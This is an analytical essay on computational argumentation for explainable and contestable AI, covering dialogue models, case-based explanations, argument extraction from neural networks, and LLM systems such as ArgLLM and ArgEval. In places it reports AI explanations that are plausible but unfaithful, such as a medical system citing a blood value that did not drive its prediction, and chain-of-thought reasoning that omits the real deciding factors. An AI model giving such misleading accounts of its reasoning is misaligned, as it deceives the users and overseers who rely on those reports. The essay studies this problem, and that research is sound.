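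The alternative separates the premises that a party commits to from those it supposes for the sake of argument. Nobody has to check an argument for consistency in advance, because an opponent can suppose its premises and derive a contradiction. SocrAPP could derive one from the views of a user who appeals to every human's right to life but supports the death penalty, and the user might then narrow the principle. D'Agostino and Modgil showed that accepted conclusions stay consistent even when a reasoner builds only some of the possible arguments.

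In 2025 van Berkel and colleagues proved that, with preferred extensions, the approach gives the same credulous conclusions as an established logic for ranked, conflicting premises. They say this is a step towards dialogues, but the result is about reasoning and does not yet give a guarantee for dialogues. For the grounded extension, they proved that every accepted conclusion is a sceptical conclusion of that logic, but found a counterexample to the converse.

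### How people argue and explain

Modgil also bases his case for dialogue on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's psychological theory that human reasoning evolved for producing and evaluating arguments in communication. On this view, someone thinking alone tends to look for reasons that support what they already believe. In a discussion, others have a motive to find the flaws, so the group does better, as long as its members want the truth or the right decision.

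Results on the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, fit this prediction. Most people fail the task alone but do better when they discuss it in a group.

Critics of the theory often object that such results do not establish why reasoning evolved, since people also reason alone to plan and solve problems. Modgil's proposal can survive that criticism because it depends only on the benefit of discussion, not on the evolutionary claim. A bigger difficulty for him is that disputes about whose values should prevail often have no correct answer, whereas anyone who sees the answer to the selection task can demonstrate it to the others. Groups discussing the task also argue among themselves, not with a machine that might know far more than they do or serve someone else's interests.

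Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources including journalists' interviews, Supreme Court transcripts and chatbot conversations. They found that people switch from explaining to arguing and back again when the person receiving an explanation questions a claim in it. This supports letting people challenge a decision in the same conversation that explains it, instead of sending their objections to a separate appeals process. However, the 85 dialogues between a person and a chatbot contained hardly any argument. People may be less inclined to argue with software, or those chatbots may have given them little chance to.

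Madumal and colleagues turned the pattern into a dialogue model and tested it with 14 people playing a railway board game on a computer. An assistant predicted the opponent's plans and explained its predictions, while a hidden researcher worded its messages. In one exchange, a player rejected a prediction and said the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the assistant agreed. Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model, partly because the researcher followed it when replying. The test did not measure whether players understood the explanations or whether their objections led to better predictions.

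## Applying the idea to learned models

In CONSULT and in the dialogues, the arguments that explain a decision are also the steps that produce it. A learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data, doesn't work this way. It computes its outputs from numerical weights, sometimes billions of them, and no single weight is a premise or a conclusion. Someone can still give sensible arguments for an output, but these may have nothing to do with how the model computed it. An explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful, that is, without reporting what actually produced the decision.

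*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* (Albini, Rago and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of the harm inaccurate explanations can cause. A system predicts that a patient is at high risk of a disease and cites a high value in a blood test. The patient changes their habits to lower it, but the model would have made the same prediction with a low value. The patient may stop trusting even a correct diagnosis if they find out, and a deceptive system stays in use if they don't. Proving the blood test wrong would not change the prediction either, so the patient could not use the explanation to contest it.

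Researchers have connected arguments to learned models in three ways. They build the arguments from outside the model, extract them from its workings, or have a language model write them and use a formal procedure to decide the outcome.

### Arguments built from outside

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, published in *Argument & Computation*, presents an explanation method that needs only a model's training data and outputs, so it suits models that a company keeps secret or that nobody can interpret. The method draws on research into how lawyers argue from precedent. Each training example becomes a past case, and each of its features favours one outcome or the other.

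The explanation takes the form of an argument game. The proponent cites a past case that had the same outcome and is as similar as possible to the new one. The opponent can point to differences that weaken the comparison, or cite a case that went the other way. The proponent then argues that the differences do not matter. The paper's running example comes from American trade-secrets law:

- Precedent, won by the plaintiff: the defendant got the secret by deception, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. However, the information was available elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders.
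- New case, also decided for the plaintiff: the defendant bribed an employee, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. However, the product could be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders.

The opponent objects that nobody was deceived this time and that reverse engineering is a new point in the defendant's favour. The proponent replies that bribery, like deception, is a questionable way to get a secret, and that a product open to reverse engineering is much like information available elsewhere. For anyone who accepts both replies, the precedent decides the new case. The outcome assumes both replies, and a critic can reject either.

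The authors tested the method on public data about 8,124 mushrooms (edible or poisonous), 7,032 telecom customers (staying or leaving) and 500 applicants to a master's programme (admitted or refused). A program used correlations to work out which outcome each feature favours. For 99.8% of the mushrooms, 91.5% of the customers and 92% of the applicants, at least one precedent had no relevant differences from the new case, so the explanation did little more than cite a precedent. On average, 77 to 106 precedents tied for best, depending on the data set, so the choice of which to show was largely arbitrary.

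The authors then explained the predictions of trained models, including wrong ones. In the admissions data, a precedent without relevant differences existed for 95% of correct predictions and 69% of wrong ones, so the lack of one was a useful warning that a prediction might be wrong. In the full customer data, the figures were 97% and 94%. Customers with similar profiles often behave differently, so the data contain a good precedent for almost any prediction.

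The method can defend any output if it can cite a precedent and has a reply to every difference between that precedent and the current case. One permitted reply is that the difference does not matter. A winning argument for an output is therefore no evidence that the output is correct, and users have to judge the assumptions.

According to the paper, the method shows how someone could justify a decision, but not how the model reached it. A company that presented the result as the model's reasons would mislead people. A challenge also doesn't change the output or the model by itself. A defendant who denies that bribery resembles deception has grounds for a complaint, but someone has to act on it.

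### Arguments extracted from the model

Antonio Rago, now a lecturer at King's, works on getting arguments out of the model itself. Rago, in *A Little of That Human Touch* (2024), describes a method that he and his colleagues developed at Imperial College London. It uses graphs in which arguments can support as well as attack one another, and in which each argument has a numerical strength. Normally, a formula known as a gradual semantics starts from the attacks and supports and calculates the strengths. Rago's method starts from numbers in the model and works out the attacks and supports:

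1. Researchers choose parts of the model that could serve as arguments, such as neurons or groups of neurons, and connections that could serve as attacks or supports.
2. They set the conditions for each relation. For example, a stronger supporter should strengthen whatever it supports.
3. For a given input, a program reads the model's values and keeps the connections that meet the conditions.

In one text classifier, a component that responds roughly to military terms attacks the classification "Business". Users can select the component to see which words activated it. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) explains several kinds of neural network through argument graphs like this. In its experiments, participants understood the explanations, which also agreed with the participants' own judgement. That agreement is not evidence that the explanations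 are faithful to the model, since a model may rely on patterns that no person would think of.

In their 2023 paper, Albini and colleagues set out what faithful extraction requires, using the term "descriptive accuracy" for a match between an explanation and the system's internal workings. Many researchers instead measure whether an explanation predicts the same outputs as the model, but two calculations can reach the same outputs in different ways.

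Three versions of descriptive accuracy have been defined for models that output probabilities. The naive version requires each feature's place in the explanation to have a basis in the model. The structural version applies to models with a known internal structure. The dialectical version is the most demanding and draws on the theory of attack and support. Suppose the patient's predicted risk is 80% with the high blood value. If it would still be 80% with a normal value and everything else unchanged, an arrow from the blood test to the prediction misleads the patient. If it would drop to 60%, the arrow has some basis.

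They prove that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score each feature's contribution, do not guarantee any of the three versions, while their argument-based method guarantees all three. In experiments, the existing methods often violated the conditions. In a user study, people's judgements mostly agreed with the dialectical version.

Faithfulness can conflict with readability. Rago notes that one gradual semantics corresponds directly to the multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network. A graph can therefore reproduce such a network's calculation, but the graph of a large network is too large to read. The 2024 survey *Argumentation and Machine Learning* describes methods that treat sets of neurons as single arguments to keep the graph manageable, but each simplification may hide something that affected the output. In 2024 Rago knew of no such graph for the transformer, the architecture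 behind large language models.

Users who delete an arrow from an extracted graph change only a description of the model. The model's weights stay the same, so this decision and later ones do too. Rago and his colleagues have built film recommenders that respond to users' feedback, but they designed the recommendation process around argument graphs from the start.

### Arguments written by a language model

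The simplest way to get reasons from a language model is to ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. But the written reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues that found such omissions, and concludes that chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decisions faithfully.

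*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes ArgLLM, a system that checks whether a claim is true. A language model writes an argument for the claim and one against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. It also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula, rather than the language model, then calculates the claim's strength, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

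The formula first combines the supporters' strengths into *S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…, and the attackers' strengths into *A* in the same way. If the claim's own base score is *b*, its final strength is:

- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers
- *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if the attackers are stronger

One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The paper reports 0.75, which the formula gives only if the claim started at about 0.71, and no argument in the graph accounts for that starting score.

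The experiments suggest that the starting score matters a great deal. Freedman and colleagues used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, adapted from tests of common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), multi-step reasoning (StrategyClaim) and medical knowledge (MedClaim). These are the accuracies for two OpenAI models of the time, with one argument on each side:

| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, model scores the claim |
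|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

When the claim starts with a neutral score, the verdict depends only on the arguments, and accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than when the model is asked directly. Letting the model set the starting score recovers most of the loss, but the verdict then depends partly on a score the model hasn't explained.

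A more recent comparison points the same way. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to judge 2,186 outcomes from six collections of debates. ArgLLM was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the same model asked directly. They tested ArgLLM only with a neutral starting score, the weaker option in the original study. Their own method, which bases its arguments on what the speakers said, reached 78.4%. It took its starting score from a separate model that was right 77.0% of the time by itself, so the arguments added only 1.4 points. With a neutral starting score, the method reached 74.8%.

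The formula did do better than a language model's own judgement. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, scores and starting point and asked it to judge, it reached only 75.1%. They also built a method for checking facts against retrieved documents, in which a formal procedure marks the acceptable evidence and a language model then gives the answer. This method loses ArgLLM's main advantage, because the language model may decide for reasons that are not in the graph.

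ArgLLM's graph faithfully shows how the scores lead to the verdict, since anyone can repeat the calculation. It does not show why the language model wrote those arguments or scored one of them at 0.9. Other researchers have kept this split between language model and calculation. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models, and *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) fixes the claim's starting score at 0.5 and adds "uncertain" as a possible verdict.

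### What a challenge changes, and for how long

Users of ArgLLM can change a verdict by changing an argument's score or adding an argument. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because an argument against it had a score of 0.9. A user spotted a fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true".

Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never move the result in the wrong direction. For example, raising the score of an argument that favours the claim cannot lower the claim's strength. But the strength may not rise, and a small rise may not change the verdict. If one attacker has a strength of 1, weakening another attacker has no effect.

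The formula also doesn't test whether the user is right, so someone who merely disliked the argument could lower its score in the same way. The graph records the new score but not the fallacy that justified it. Adding a counter-argument would preserve the reason, but someone would then have to decide how strong that counter-argument is.

The correction also applies to only one claim, because the language model writes new arguments for the next claim and may repeat the fallacy. Dejl, Williams and Toni call this local contestability and contrast it with global contestability, in which a correction to one case improves decisions on others. Their system, ArgEval, has a language model read policy documents and build a general argument graph for each option, a job that CONSULT's developers did by hand. Each argument has conditions for when it applies. For each case, the language model only extracts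 the facts, and the system drops the arguments whose conditions those facts do not meet.

They tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. They invented 360 patients to cover every combination of chosen values for age, general fitness, tumour location, sex and a genetic marker. Rules reviewed by a cancer specialist determined whether each of nine treatments was suitable for each patient.

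In the experiment on challenges, Dejl and colleagues chose a version of ArgEval with middling results and examined one patient. The system ranked a higher dose of radiotherapy too highly, so they adjusted the scores of the arguments for and against it. It also did not treat a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as ruling out surgery, so they clarified two definitions. After these changes, the share of recommendations that matched the specialist's rules rose from 80.1% to 87.8% across all patients. The same language model also scored 87.8% when asked directly.

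This is good evidence that a correction can last, but the test favoured a large effect. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so clarifying one definition could help up to 120 of them. The researchers also made the changes themselves, knowing the correct answers. A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so a hospital would need to control who could make corrections. Patients might reasonably have the right to dispute their own recommendations, but not to change other patients'.

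### Language models and argument schemes

Modgil's proposed dialogues need language models that can both write arguments for and against a claim and recognise which argument scheme someone is using, because the scheme determines which critical questions to ask. In 2024 Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues reported that, in preliminary investigations, language models could classify arguments by scheme and explain their choices. Like human annotators, the models struggled to tell similar schemes apart. They could produce sample dialogues, but had limited ability to identify which critical question an argument was answering. The paper gives no scores, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones it describes.

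The ArgEval experiments later tested the idea indirectly. For some versions, the researchers worked with a medical expert to write a scheme for recommending treatments, then gave it to the language model. The scheme's critical questions concern contraindications, evidence of benefit and better alternatives. Adding the scheme improved the match with the specialist's rules in six of eight comparisons, by up to 25 percentage points. It worsened the match in the other two, by up to 15 points, so a language model will not necessarily use a good scheme well.

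### Does contestable AI need argumentation?

Leofante and colleagues say that contesting a decision requires a system that explains itself, a person with grounds for objecting, a way for the two to interact, and a system that can fix the problem. They argue that most AI systems are too static for this because they offer at most a single explanation and cannot revise how they decide. They consider computational argumentation ideally suited to the task.

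They illustrate the need for explanations with a model that refuses loans to people who have taken career breaks. An applicant shown only feature scores would learn just that her breaks counted against her. If she can see the rule that treats any break as a lack of continuous employment, she can object that it penalises parental leave. The bank could then add an exception.

The example supports showing people the reasoning but doesn't establish that argumentation is necessary. The model consists of three readable rules, and the remedy is to amend one of them. This fits a rival approach from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

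In reply, the paper on the case-based method argues that its system doesn't compete with the model's predictions, and that researchers should develop and test both approaches. But its results give Rudin considerable support. On the customer data, the best of six models was logistic regression, which is simple enough for a person to inspect. A decision tree, which is also readable, was perfect on the mushroom data and scored 0.947 on admissions, against 0.964 for the best model (on a scale where 1 is perfect). For tables of data like these, which resemble those banks use, an opaque model may offer too little extra accuracy to justify the trouble of explaining it.

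Rudin's approach is harder to apply to free-text tasks, where language models are most useful. An interpretable model also does not automatically let people add new reasons. An applicant can read a decision tree and see that it has no branch for her circumstances, but someone must rebuild the tree before her objection counts. In an argument graph, her objection can be added as a new node.

The evidence is mixed for another claim made by supporters of argumentation, that it resembles human reasoning. *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation* describes an experiment by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which people read conversations and chose an argument to continue them. Whether the formal theory accepted an argument was a poor predictor of their choices. A simple measure of the argument's relevance, based on its distance in the graph from the latest argument and from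 the main topic, predicted them better. An explanation that lists only accepted arguments may therefore omit the one a person most wants to discuss.
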